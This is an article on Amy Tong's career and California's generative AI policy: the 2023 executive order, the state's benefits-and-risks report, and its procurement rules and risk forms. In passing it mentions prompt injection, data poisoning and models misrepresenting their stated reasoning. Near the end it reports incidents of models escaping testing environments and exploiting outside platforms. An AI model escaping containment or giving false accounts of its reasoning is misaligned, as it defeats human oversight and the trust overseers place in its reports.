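# Amy Tong and California's state reports on generative AI risks

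## Tong's career and the 2023 executive order

Amy Tong is an American technologist and public official who was Secretary of the California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) from 2022 to 2025. GovOps, a cabinet-level agency, oversees the state's purchasing, technology, personnel and tax collection. From September 2023, it led work on the state government's use of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI), which produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request.

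Tong had spent her career running government computer systems. Her views on AI risk matter because, as secretary, she oversaw how the state, a very large customer, bought and used AI, including what a department must check before it signs a contract, where it may test a tool, and what its staff must learn first. The Legislature and the governor, not Tong, set the rules for companies that develop AI. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office listed 17 AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed within a month, including one that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Newsom also vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

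### Career to 2023

Tong came to the United States with her family in 1986. *Amy Tong*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), traces her commitment to public service to the family's reliance on public services while they settled in California. Her first state job was as an entry-level programmer at the State Water Resources Control Board, according to *Amy Tong*, a profile from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). *Governor Brown Announces Appointments* (2016), from the governor's office, dates her time there from 1994 to 2008 and lists only the title of acting chief information officer, presumably her last at the board. She then ran the data center of the state employees' pension fund until 2011 and spent a year as chief technology officer of the State Board of Equalization, a tax agency. (Later releases name the Department of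 Tax and Fee Administration, which took over that board's tasks in 2017.) She went on to hold technology posts at the California Lottery and the Health and Human Services Agency.

In 2016 Tong became acting director of the California Department of Technology (CDT), and Governor Jerry Brown made the appointment permanent on June 30. The director of CDT is also the state's chief information officer. Newsom reappointed her in April 2020. Techwire's *Newsom Reappoints Tong as State CIO* credited her tenure with a shift to cloud computing and a simpler purchasing system, and reported criticism from some state lawmakers over technology failures at the Department of Motor Vehicles. According to PPIC, she guided the development of more than 40 new technology tools during the COVID-19 pandemic, including some for tracking hospital capacity and vaccination.

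Tong moved in January 2022 to the Office of Digital Innovation, which the state had created in 2019 to modernize its websites and public-facing digital services, as StateScoop's *California CIO Amy Tong moved into innovation role* reported. On February 7 Newsom announced her appointment as secretary of GovOps (the Stanford profile gives March). In *Governor Newsom Appoints Government Operations Agency and State Transportation Agency Secretaries*, his office quoted him on bringing "government technology into the 21st century". The announcement, made nine months before ChatGPT's release, does not mention AI.

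### What GovOps controls

The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is one of 11 cabinet-level agencies that report to the governor. By its own count, it oversees 14 departments, boards and offices with more than 23,000 employees. Some have little to do with AI policy, such as the two big public pension funds and the board that compensates victims of violent crime. Others hold most of the state government's power over its own technology. The Department of General Services handles procurement, and the Department of Human Resources classifies jobs and trains staff. The Office of Data and Innovation, formerly the Office of Digital Innovation, helps departments design usable services.

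CDT matters most here because it approves and oversees all state information technology projects, sets technology policy and runs the State Data Center. Tong's authority over it was limited, however. Under state law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, CDT is part of GovOps, but its director (Liana Bailey-Crimmins by 2023) reports directly to the governor on information technology. Tong therefore coordinated the technical work on GenAI more than she commanded it, and each department's leadership decided whether to adopt a particular tool.

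### What generative AI is

*Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), the state's first product of Newsom's order, explains generative AI mainly by contrasting it with what it calls conventional AI. A conventional system does one task or a few, such as detecting fraud, sorting images or recommending products. Its developers train it on a dataset chosen for that task and can score it with standard measures of accuracy, precision (how many of the cases it flags are real) and recall (how many of the real cases it flags).

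A GenAI product runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model whose training data can span the entire internet. One model can serve many applications, and people use it by typing requests in ordinary language. Its output is harder to score because quality depends partly on human judgment and fluent output may still be false.

The difference matters in practice to a purchasing agency. A department can test a fraud detector on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, but a chatbot that answers questions about business taxes can go wrong in ways that nobody thought to list in the contract. The state drew the distinction a little too neatly, though. It associated conventional AI with rule-based systems and decision trees, yet image classifiers, one of its own examples of conventional AI, have mostly run on neural networks for years.

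SB 896, a 2024 bill on the state's use of GenAI, also defines the term. Its definition is based on "derived synthetic content" that emulates the structure and characteristics of the training data, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### The order and its tasks

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) on September 6, 2023. Most of its preamble covers AI's promise, including advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, and California's position as home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies. In a single clause on the dangers, Newsom called for "measured guardrails" against risks and malicious uses including bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, deception, and discrimination or bias. "We're neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside," he said in the accompanying release, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*.

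The dangers on that list have different sources. Discrimination can result from the state's own use of a tool, such as to decide who receives a benefit. Bioterrorism would come from someone else misusing a model the state neither built nor bought, and state purchasing rules would do little to prevent that. The tasks in the order mostly concern the state's own conduct, so AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

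For the first task, GovOps, CDT, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development had 60 days to send the governor a report. It had to cover the most beneficial uses of GenAI in state government and the risks to individuals, communities and state workers. Newsom asked for particular attention to high-risk uses, such as using GenAI to make consequential decisions about access to essential goods and services.

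The order required two centers within the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), one for cybersecurity and one for threat assessment, to conduct a separate analysis of how GenAI could endanger critical energy infrastructure, including through mass casualty events. They had to work with CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol, give the governor a classified briefing, and publish what recommendations they could. The recommendations had to cover how to test and monitor systems for unintended behavior and keep them under effective human control. This was the part of the order closest to the concerns of researchers who study catastrophic AI risk, and only CDT's share of it fell within Tong's agency.

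Much of the rest fell to GovOps and its departments:

- guidelines for buying and using GenAI, which had to build on the NIST framework, a voluntary federal guide to managing AI risk, and on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights
- guidelines for judging a tool's effect on vulnerable communities, which were to inform whether and how a department deploys it
- revised project approval, procurement and contract terms
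- a "sandbox", meaning an isolated and monitored computing environment in which departments can test tools before using them in real services
- training for state workers, and criteria for judging what GenAI does to their jobs

Every agency under the governor also had to appoint a senior manager to list its current high-risk uses of GenAI for CDT, and had to consider pilot projects by July 2024. The pilots had to measure whether GenAI improved Californians' access to services and whether it helped state employees do their work. Agency lawyers had to watch for GenAI's effects on the regulations their agencies administer. The business office was to seek a partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford and hold a joint summit with them in 2024. Most of these tasks involved consulting state workers or their unions.

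The last paragraph before Newsom's signature states that the order creates no rights or benefits enforceable against the state, its agencies or its employees. A resident misled by a badly chosen chatbot could not sue a department for skipping a step in the order, and a union could not use the order to compel a late report. Enforcement depended on the governor's authority over the agencies. A year later the Legislature wrote part of the scheme into law with SB 896, which requires CDT and Cal OES to update the reports that the order began. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) also told Cal OES to extend its infrastructure analysis to water and then to communications. A further executive order on state purchasing followed in March 2026.

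### Due dates and delivery

The first report came out on November 21, 2023, according to Wood (2023) in *California Published First Report on Generative AI Risks, Potential Use Cases*. GovOps announced the purchasing guidelines on March 21, 2024, in *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024), and the guidelines on vulnerable communities on December 20, 2024, in *California releases Guidelines for Evaluating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024). The state's list of *Reports* gives the months for the contract terms and the workforce documents.

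| Task | Responsible | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on benefits and risks | GovOps, CDT, Office of Data and Innovation, business office | November 5, 2023 | November 21, 2023 |
| Purchasing and use guidelines | GovOps, General Services, CDT, cybersecurity center | January 2024 | March 21, 2024 |
| Energy infrastructure risk analysis | Two Cal OES centers with partners | March 2024 | Governor's office described the work as continuing on September 29, 2024 |
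| Sandbox for pilots | CDT | March 2024 | Pilots began moving in from May 2024 |
| Consideration of pilots | All agencies under the governor | July 2024 | Agreements with vendors announced May 9, 2024 |
| Training for state workers | GovOps, CDT, Human Resources, labor agency | July 2024 | Report on a GenAI-ready workforce, July 2024 |
| Guidelines on vulnerable communities | GovOps, CDT, Office of Data and Innovation | July 2024 | December 20, 2024 |
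| Revised approval, procurement and contract terms | GovOps, General Services, CDT | January 2025 | Executive summary, February 2025 |
| Criteria for effects on the workforce | GovOps, Human Resources, labor agency | January 1, 2025 | July 2025 |

The inventory of high-risk uses was also due on November 5, 2023, and the order made the senior managers responsible for maintaining it after that. In *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024), CDT reminded all state entities that they must continue to keep a GenAI inventory.

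Some of the delays were trivial. The first report, on a new technology, was sixteen days late, and the purchasing guidelines missed their end-of-January deadline by about seven weeks. The guidelines on vulnerable communities were about five months late and the workforce criteria about six, but the pilots stayed on schedule, so the state began testing tools before it had finished writing the guidance for judging them. GovOps's list of milestones, *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, shows that the state sought proposals from vendors in January 2024, two months before the purchasing guidelines appeared. By May it had agreements with five vendors, according to NASCIO's *CA State CIO Special Recognition* (2024). One of the five problems it had picked for GenAI was access to health and social services for people with limited English, the sort of group that the December guidelines were meant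 to protect. This did not breach the order, because a test in a sandbox is not a deployment, but the early pilots went ahead before the state had published its guidance on vulnerable communities.

### "The middle ground"

Tong explained the approach in an October 2023 interview with StateScoop, a news site that covers state government technology, about a month after the order and before the first report appeared. "We're taking the middle ground," she said. She described pilots as the state's way to learn the risks, and transparency as the basis of public trust.

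She repeated her position on pilots in November. KEYT's *Governor's Office issues initial generative artificial intelligence report on Tuesday* identifies her as leader of the multi-agency team behind the report and quotes her as saying that the state would learn to deploy the technology "through careful use and well-designed trials". Such trials are a sensible way to find out whether a tool mistranslates a benefits form or gives taxpayers wrong answers. They can reveal little about bioterrorism or an attack on the power grid, and the order had assigned the grid to Cal OES.

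Transparency was also limited. Newsom required the purchasing guidelines to address notifying the public when materials come from GenAI, a duty that fell to Tong's agency. The full findings on energy infrastructure, however, were to go to the governor in a classified briefing.

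## The November 2023 report on benefits and risks

The 34-page report of November 2023 was the state's first attempt to work out what GenAI could do for its departments and what could go wrong. State staff read research papers and other governments' policies, and took comments from academics, companies and community groups, but did not name them. They ran no experiments. An appendix lists their reading, which ranged from interim rules for city employees in San José, Boston and Seattle to China's policy on generative AI and papers on hallucination (output that presents invented material as fact). This was a sensible method given that they had 60 days to write the report. It allowed staff to identify kinds of failure that researchers had already described, but not to estimate how often any of them would occur in a California benefits office.

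The state based its whole analysis on the contrast between GenAI and conventional AI. It also warned that companies had designed many of the most widely available models in 2023 to demonstrate what was possible, not to solve a particular problem, so the free versions could give inaccurate, fabricated or biased answers.

This led to four interim principles for state employees, pending the purchasing guidelines. Employees should use only GenAI tools that the state provided, on approved equipment. They should never give residents' data to free services such as ChatGPT or Google Bard. They should disclose GenAI content and explain in plain language how a system contributed to a service. They should also check the output for accuracy and paraphrase it instead of copying it. The advice to paraphrase is odd. It forces employees to read the text, but rewording doesn't correct errors and makes the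 text's origin harder to see.

### Six groups of benefits

The state sorted the possible uses into six groups:

- **Summarizing and classifying.** A department could summarize meetings or analyze the public's comments on a policy.
- **Tailoring services to people.** GenAI could pick out groups who might need more outreach, such as people who claim a tax credit for low earners and could use local job training.
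- **Languages and formats.** It could help experts translate forms and websites, or turn educational materials into audio, large print or braille.
- **Software.** It could explain unfamiliar code and convert old programs, such as those written in the decades-old language COBOL, into modern languages.
- **Finding patterns in data.** Security teams could use it to spot attacks in network logs, and engineers to assess damage to infrastructure from drone and satellite images.
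- **Environmental sustainability.** It could plan shorter routes for buses and waste trucks, or model the carbon footprint of a construction project. (Some of the people consulted pointed out that GenAI has environmental costs of its own.)

Several of the suggested uses are weak arguments for GenAI in particular. The state's own comparison of GenAI and conventional AI lists anomaly detection, text classification and fraud detection as examples of conventional AI, but fraud detection also appears among the suggested uses of GenAI. A department that wants to catch false tax claims may do better with conventional AI, because it can count that system's errors.

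The state gave no estimate of costs or savings for any use, and some of the report's language reads more like marketing than assessment, such as the claim that coding tools could "slash timelines, reduce bugs, and democratize development". The state did tell government leaders to favor proposals with the highest potential benefits over those that improved little on existing ways of working.

### How the state sorted the risks

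The state took seven risk categories from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, security and resiliency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. Each is a quality that a trustworthy system should have, and the risk is that a system will fall short of it. The framework did not specifically address GenAI or California's circumstances, so the state added an eighth category, effects on workers.

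Within each category it then asked how a risk compared with those of earlier AI. A *shared* risk is one that older systems already posed, with no significant difference in severity or scale. A *new* risk comes from GenAI's ability to produce high-quality text, images, audio and video. An *amplified* risk existed before, but at least one of five things has made it worse:

- GenAI is cheaper or easier to use.
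- It acts faster or on a larger scale.
- It affects more systems or processes.
- Its larger and more varied training data give bad actors more openings.
- Its supply chain is more complex, with several producers and consumers.

The state said that IBM's AI ethics framework, which refers to traditional, amplified and new risks, helped inform this structure. For each category, the table gives one example of each kind of risk, where the state listed one.

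| Category | Shared with older AI | Amplified | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | None listed | Models that go out of date | Hallucination |
| Safety | None listed | Misuse in critical areas such as housing or health care | Help with making weapons |
| Accountability and transparency | No standard audit trail | Vendors that do not disclose AI in their products | Unclear liability for harmful content |
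| Security and resiliency | Data breaches | Data poisoning (bad data in the training set) | Prompt injection (input that manipulates a model into undesirable actions) |
| Explainability and interpretability | Decisions that nobody can explain | More complex and opaque models | Users who take a model's explanation for real logic |
| Privacy | Collecting more data than necessary | Difficulty of erasing personal data from a model | Deepfakes of real people |
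| Fairness | Lower accuracy for under-represented groups | Discriminatory recommendations | Worse performance in languages other than English |
| Workforce | Poor conditions for people who label training data | Job losses | None listed |

Sorting the risks this way helps a department decide where to put its effort. It can probably rely on its existing controls for shared risks and concentrate on the others. Prompt injection, for instance, calls for defenses that were unnecessary for a fraud detector. But the lack of any shared risk in the first two categories is hard to defend and looks like haste, because conventional AI can also be inaccurate or unsafe.

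A larger weakness is that the scheme sorts risks by novelty, which is a poor guide to how much they matter. The state said it had put the categories in no particular order or weight. Its list of new safety risks includes both unintentional profanity in output and help for people trying to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Weapons, manipulation and misstated reasoning

The state wrote that GenAI might enable bad actors to "design, synthesize, or acquire" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also gave the examples of a malicious user who engineers dangerous biological material and a drug discovery system that creates harmful substances. The appendix cites a paper on whether language models could widen access to biotechnology with dangerous uses. The state did not estimate how likely these risks were. It called for "careful governance" in sensitive fields but proposed no measure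 specific to weapons. It left attacks on the power grid to the separate classified analysis that Newsom had ordered.

The report was more specific about manipulation. It warned that as models got better at applying human psychology, someone could use them to influence beliefs, addict people to a platform or induce them to spread disinformation. It also warned that someone could submit large volumes of fake public comments on a proposed rule. The report's first group of benefits included using GenAI to summarize public comments. It did not connect this use with the risk of fake comments, which could leave a department with a summary of opinions that no resident held.

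The most technical of the three warnings is about the explanations GenAI models give for their answers. The state warned that models "have been shown to misrepresent their stated reasoning" and linked to a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. This matters for a government because a resident who loses a benefit is owed a reason, and an official who asks the model for one may get a plausible account that has little to do with how the model produced its answer.

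The report discussed people who misuse AI and systems that fail in unexpected ways, but it did not list the risk of a system escaping its operators' control.

### High-risk systems and three levels of oversight

The state used a definition the Legislature had just passed, effective January 1, 2024, to decide how closely a department should watch a tool. Under that definition, a high-risk automated decision system is one that a department uses to "assist or replace human discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect". These include decisions that materially affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

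The state then suggested three levels of oversight. For a low-risk tool, a department need only monitor measures such as the number of users, time saved and output quality. For a moderate-risk tool, it should also run short evaluations that compare the work with and without the tool. Before releasing a high-risk tool, the department should ask whether it is necessary, assess it for fairness, privacy, security and safety, and have testers try to make it fail, a practice known as red-teaming. After release, it should watch for security holes and unequal results, collect feedback from affected communities and give people a way to appeal.

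A tool that translates web pages makes no decision about anyone, so it falls outside the legal definition. Light monitoring seems enough for a page of office hours, but a page that gives the income limit for a benefit is a harder case. If the tool gets the limit wrong in Hmong, for example, some families who qualify will never apply, and they will have no decision to appeal. The state knew that models perform worse in languages with less training data, and it wanted translation tools to help experts, with a quality check before residents saw the result. However, its levels include no rule for distinguishing a page of office hours from a page of income limits.

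Suppose a department wants GenAI to read applications for food aid and recommend approval or denial. This would be a high-risk system under the law. Food aid is not among the law's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and losing the aid is surely a significant effect. The definition also covers systems that only assist, so it applies even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The state called it "critical" to have a human reviewer for any GenAI output that leads to a decision about eligibility. That review is difficult because the model's own explanation may be false, and the state warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. A careful reviewer would have to go back to the application, which would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

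Many real tools fall between these cases. In *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), CalMatters' transcript of a February hearing in Sacramento, Addie Cooke of Google describes a chatbot that her company supports at New York's labor department. It answers questions about unemployment claims in 14 languages and can explain why a payment was smaller than expected, but the department chose not to let it make any determinations. California would probably not label such a chatbot high-risk, even though a wrong answer could cost someone money.

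The scheme is least useful at the borders between risk levels. The state gave no probabilities for any risk, set no thresholds between the levels, and did not define moderate risk. It also treated voluntary adoption by staff as a sign that a low-risk tool was effective, although people readily adopt tools whose mistakes they don't notice. Even the legal definition leaves room for judgment. The state reported no high-risk systems in 2025 and six in 2026, although some of the six were years old, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

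A more basic problem is that the definition covers only decisions about individuals. Weapons, disinformation and mass manipulation, which the state had listed a few pages earlier, all fall outside it. Converting old software probably does too. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told the same hearing that California's unemployment insurance still depended on a programming language from 1959. Using a GenAI tool to translate such a program would not involve decisions about individual claimants, but one mistake in the new code could change thousands of payments.

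The state could answer that the definition suits its purpose, since its departments control only their own uses of AI. Newsom judged risk in a similar way when he vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 bill on large models. He objected that it did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved in critical decisions, according to the California Governor's Office. Judging risk by use works well for a hiring tool but much less well for weapons, because that danger depends on what the model can do for anyone who asks. A department may use a model for a harmless newsletter tool while someone elsewhere asks the same model about pathogens.

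### Release and reception

Tong's statement at the release was about adoption. "California can pioneer thoughtful and innovative approaches to GenAI adoption in state government," she said, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Generative AI has ‘significant, beneficial’ uses for state government*. She also spoke of careful use and of well-designed trials aimed at making government employees' work easier and improving services. She named no risk, although the risk analysis takes up about a third of the report. This omission is weak evidence of her views, since the statement was only two sentences in a press release and she had told StateScoop a month earlier that pilots were a way to learn the risks. Newsom called the report an "important first step" and spoke of understanding the risks while looking for ways to use the benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks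 of using artificial intelligence in state government*.

News outlets emphasized different parts of the report. The Los Angeles Times highlighted the risks of dangerous medical advice and help with chemical and nuclear weapons. Wood also noted the weapons risk, along with the state's optimism about leading in government use of AI. Route Fifty, which covers state and local government, wrote mostly about the benefits and did not mention weapons.

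Outside experts mostly discussed the state's own use of the technology. In KTVU's *California report highlights benefits and risks of generative AI use*, Roxana Daneshjou, an AI researcher at Stanford's medical school, said she did not think the models were ready for "any kind of standalone decision-making" and that nobody should assume, without testing them, that they would improve things. Her comments support the state's demand for human review, but they also show how little testing lay behind its list of benefits. In the same story Jon Gacek, an executive at the AI company Veritone with an obvious commercial interest, agreed that regulation was necessary and described GenAI as "not scary" and "quite fun". The Bay Area Council, a business group, praised Newsom's approach as proactive and thoughtful in its *Council Statement on Gov. Newsom’s AI Announcement*.

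At the February 2024 hearing, Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at UC Berkeley, cited a GovOps report as one of several leading frameworks that made human review central. She presumably meant this report, although she dated it to September 2023. But according to CalMatters' transcript, she urged senators not to concentrate on GenAI alone, because employers combine many kinds of technology in one system, from simple data analysis upward. This is a good objection to the report's design, since a resident wrongly denied a benefit has the same complaint whether the fault lies in a language model or an old scoring formula. Bernhardt also wanted public employees to help choose and oversee the tools, starting before purchasing begins, because they are best placed to see how a tool will affect the people they serve.

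### The promise of updates

In answer to complaints about gaps, the state described the report as a preliminary analysis, acknowledged that future updates would have to address some of the new risks, and promised to "regularly assess and update the findings" as significant developments occurred.

In 2024 the Legislature turned the promise into a loose legal duty. The Senate passed Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896 by 38 votes to none. An early-summer version would have written the report's required contents into law and had the state's privacy regulator help write it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024). Both provisions were removed before Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), requires CDT to update the report "as needed"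 to respond to significant developments, under the guidance of GovOps and two of its departments. It sets no date and does not define a significant development. The law is stricter about threats to critical infrastructure, requiring that the Legislature receive a summary of them every year.

SB 896 strengthened the principle of disclosure. A department that uses GenAI to communicate directly with someone about services or benefits must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. The disclaimer must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call.

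No updated edition had appeared by the summer of 2026. In late July, the State of California's list of its GenAI reports still had only the November 2023 version, as did the California Government Operations Agency's list in early August. The later documents on both lists cover other subjects, such as training and vulnerable communities. Newsom had also asked outside experts for advice on the most advanced models, and they reported in June 2025 (Governor of California, 2025).

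GovOps published another risk report on November 18, 2026, under Tong's successor, Nick Maduros. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that it followed a September order from Newsom, who had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier. The new report is aimed at companies that develop AI, whereas the 2023 report was for departments that might use it. The state did not present the new report as an update. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the new report's main recommendations: mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The announcement also refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside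 platforms. These incidents seem to qualify as significant developments under SB 896, and they involve the danger that the 2023 report left out.

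## The rules for buying and using generative AI, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 the state issued a procedure for buying GenAI, based on the risks it had listed. The State of California (2024) wrote its *GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* for people who handle contracts, such as purchasing staff, chief information officers (CIOs), security officers and lawyers. Despite the word "Guidelines" in the title, much of the 16-page document consists of requirements. The state called it interim guidance and planned a final policy for 2025, after more piloting and research.

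### Incidental and intentional purchases

A department's duties depend on what it set out to buy. In an incidental purchase, GenAI is only a component of some other product or service. In an intentional purchase, the department wants a GenAI product from the start. Because GenAI can arrive inside ordinary software, every state body has three duties, even if it has no plans to buy any:

1. Make one executive, usually the CIO, responsible for monitoring GenAI continuously.
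2. Attend mandatory training for executives and purchasing staff.
3. Review staff policy and annual training so that employees know which uses are acceptable.

A body that sets out to buy GenAI has five more:

4. Identify a business need and study possible solutions before buying.
5. Talk openly with the employees who will use the tool.
6. Assess the tool's risks and possible effects.
7. Prepare the data and test the tool before putting it into service.
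8. Set up a team to keep evaluating GenAI and what it does to the department's work.

A department can't do any of this if it doesn't know that a product contains GenAI, so the state first required vendors to disclose it. From March 21, 2024, every solicitation had to tell bidders to identify any GenAI in their offers, whatever the price and whether or not the purchase involved information technology. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Inventory, Procurement, and Risk Assessment* (2024), the letter that announced the new policies, gave departments until the end of April to comply fully. Each bidder also had to fill in a fact sheet. If a bidder disclosed GenAI, the purchasing official had to consult the department's CIO before awarding the contract. The state also prohibited departments from buying GenAI by quick methods that skip the written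 solicitation.

The rules still apply after a department signs a contract. The department must go back to CDT before it agrees to a change that adds GenAI, alters the underlying technology or changes the level of risk, but not for a routine change that adds only time or money. It must also consult CDT if it finds that a vendor has added GenAI without its consent. This last rule is sensible for software that changes every few weeks, but it depends on someone in the department noticing the new feature.

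Until July 1, 2024, departments had to consult CDT on every GenAI purchase. Since then, they have had to rate each purchase as low, moderate or high risk, and they must consult CDT before the award only if the risk is moderate or high.

### How a department sets the risk level

The CIO sets the level on form SIMM 5305-F, named after the state's information management manual, and signs it with the department's information security officer. In the current version, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), the CIO names the product and its model, describes the work GenAI will support, and lists the safeguards, along with any features the department will switch off.

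A tool's risk level is the highest of three ratings, which cover the type of data, the use, and the damage that a security failure could do. Any personal or confidential information makes the tool high-risk. CDT gives examples for rating the use. The security officer rates the possible damage under a federal standard, FIPS 199, by judging what would happen if someone disclosed the information, altered it or made the system unavailable. A tool with a low security rating and a moderate use is therefore still high-risk if it processes confidential data.

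The June 2024 version, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2024), used only the data and the use. The examples have changed too:

| Level | Examples in June 2024 | Examples in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Spam filters, malware detection, grammar tools | The same, plus tools for summarizing, translating and creating content |
| Moderate | Chatbots, output for public use, drafts based on public information | Chatbots, coding tools, tax or legal information, eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance |
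| High | Personal data, decisions on benefit claims, decisions affecting public safety | Personal or confidential data, safety decisions such as water treatment ratios |

Moving eligibility assessments to the moderate group probably matters little in practice, because an application for income assistance contains a name and financial details, which would raise the rating back to high. The treatment of human review is a bigger problem. A tool that supports decisions without using confidential data is low-risk if a qualified expert checks its output against the original source, and moderate-risk if nobody does. A department can therefore lower a tool's rating by promising a check, although the state warned in 2023 that reviewers tend to trust machines too much.

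Only moderate and high-risk tools require the second part of the form, where the CIO must confirm a list of minimum safeguards, including human verification of the output and the ability to keep a service running if the tool fails. The CIO must also explain how the department will catch hallucinations and how a customer can appeal an error, and say whether the tool makes decisions in the areas named in the legal definition of a high-risk system. It would make more sense to ask that last question before setting the risk level, since a department that wrongly rates a tool as low risk never reaches it.

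CDT made most of these changes in February 2025, when it rewrote the form. It extended the assessment to renewals, systems that departments build themselves, tools they already had, and free services into which employees enter state data. It also stopped requiring departments to explain what alternatives they had considered. A missing privacy assessment no longer automatically makes a tool high-risk, and the assessment need only be available on request. CDT also removed a requirement that any model posing a risk to national security or public health had been reported to the federal government during training. That reporting came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, with which CDT had aligned the 2024 form. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

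The only change in the August 2025 version is that the CIO must now confirm that the department's labor relations officer has received and reviewed the form. This gives the officer early notice of a tool that may change people's jobs, but no power to veto it. The public gets no such notice because CDT treats completed forms as confidential.

### Two purchases under the rules

Suppose a department renews its office software and the new version includes a writing assistant. The department wanted office software, so this is an incidental purchase, and only the first three duties apply. The CIO must still complete the form. If employees will use the assistant only to correct grammar in public notices, the rating is low. The CIO sends the form to CDT, which may audit it, but the department does not have to consult CDT before the award.

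If employees use the same assistant to polish letters about residents' medical claims, it processes personal information and its rating changes to high-risk. The department must then complete the second part and consult CDT. Most offices handle some personal information, and a contract can't control what employees paste into the tool. The department would have to restrict the assistant, switch it off or accept the high rating. Classifying the purchase as "incidental" reduces the department's duties but is a poor measure of the danger.

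A tax agency that wants a chatbot for its call center is making an intentional purchase, so all eight duties apply. It has to define the problem (such as long phone waits), consult the agents who answer the calls, and test the tool on its own tax material. A chatbot that gives general tax information is moderate-risk even if it has no access to taxpayers' records. If callers enter tax identification numbers, it is high-risk. Either way, the agency must consult CDT before awarding the contract.

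Human verification is the hardest safeguard for this agency to meet. If the chatbot talks to callers directly, nobody can check each answer before a caller reads it. The agency could instead give the chatbot to its agents, who would read each suggested answer and decide whether to use it. CDT also suggests a set of approved answers to common questions, which makes errors less likely but gives up some of the flexibility that makes GenAI attractive. The form has a "not applicable" box beside each safeguard, but the instructions say departments must meet all of them.

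### The denied unemployment claims and Tong's reply

The main criticism came in the week of the release, in a CalMatters article that ran in The Press Democrat as *If California government wants to use AI, it will have to follow these new rules*. The rules cover only GenAI, and older kinds of AI had already hurt Californians. According to the article, a 2022 report from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office found that the Employment Development Department (EDD) had denied more than 600,000 unemployment claims after it began using ID.me to verify identities and a Thomson Reuters algorithm to detect fraud. (The article also refers to "millions" of wrongful denials, which its own figure doesn't support, and it does not separate the effects of the two products.)

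Responding from an Nvidia conference in San Jose, Tong said the aim was to make sure the state used AI in an ethical, transparent and trustworthy way. The article paraphrases her as saying that the guidelines were not weak just because they would not have stopped the inaccurate flagging of unemployment claims. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, compared the work to a book, with the contract rules as only the introduction or table of contents and later guidance on training, marginalized communities and effects on workers as the chapters.

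Grant Fergusson, a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and a leading critic of California's unemployment system, had studied state AI contracts worth more than $700 million in total and found that about half involved fraud detection. He called the California case one of the worst harms he had come across, but he thought the state deserved credit for being among the first to formalize rules for buying AI. He counted only about half a dozen states with any policy on automated decisions.

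Tong's reply addresses the criticism that the rules are weak, but not that they are incomplete. Newsom's order was about GenAI, and rules can be strict within a limited scope. Some of the protections would have been relevant at EDD. The June 2024 form classed decisions on benefit claims as high-risk, which meant human verification and a consultation with CDT. But these protections would not have applied to EDD's software because, under the guidelines, machine learning and decision support are not GenAI on their own.

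The state's own documents also make the boundary hard to defend, since both the guidelines and the 2023 report list fraud detection as a use of GenAI. A department would have to go through the whole procedure to buy a GenAI fraud detector but could skip it for an older kind. Porat's promised chapters did not remove this gap, because they were also about GenAI.

### The inventory of high-risk systems

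A separate law, AB 302 of 2023, covers the older technology. It requires CDT to report to the Legislature each year on every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy, including systems based on ordinary statistics. The law does not itself ban or restrict any system.

The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), found no high-risk systems. CDT had asked 204 agencies and received 198 replies (197 elsewhere in the same document). EDD and the prison department both replied.

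Johnson (2025) was skeptical in CalMatters, quoting an anonymous source who saw little difference between the state's definition of a high-risk system and the "consequential decisions" in a pending bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The source thought that the empty inventory and the legislative analyses of that bill could not both be true. "I can't fully explain that," said Porat, who suggested that some agencies might have been considering future systems that did not meet the definition.

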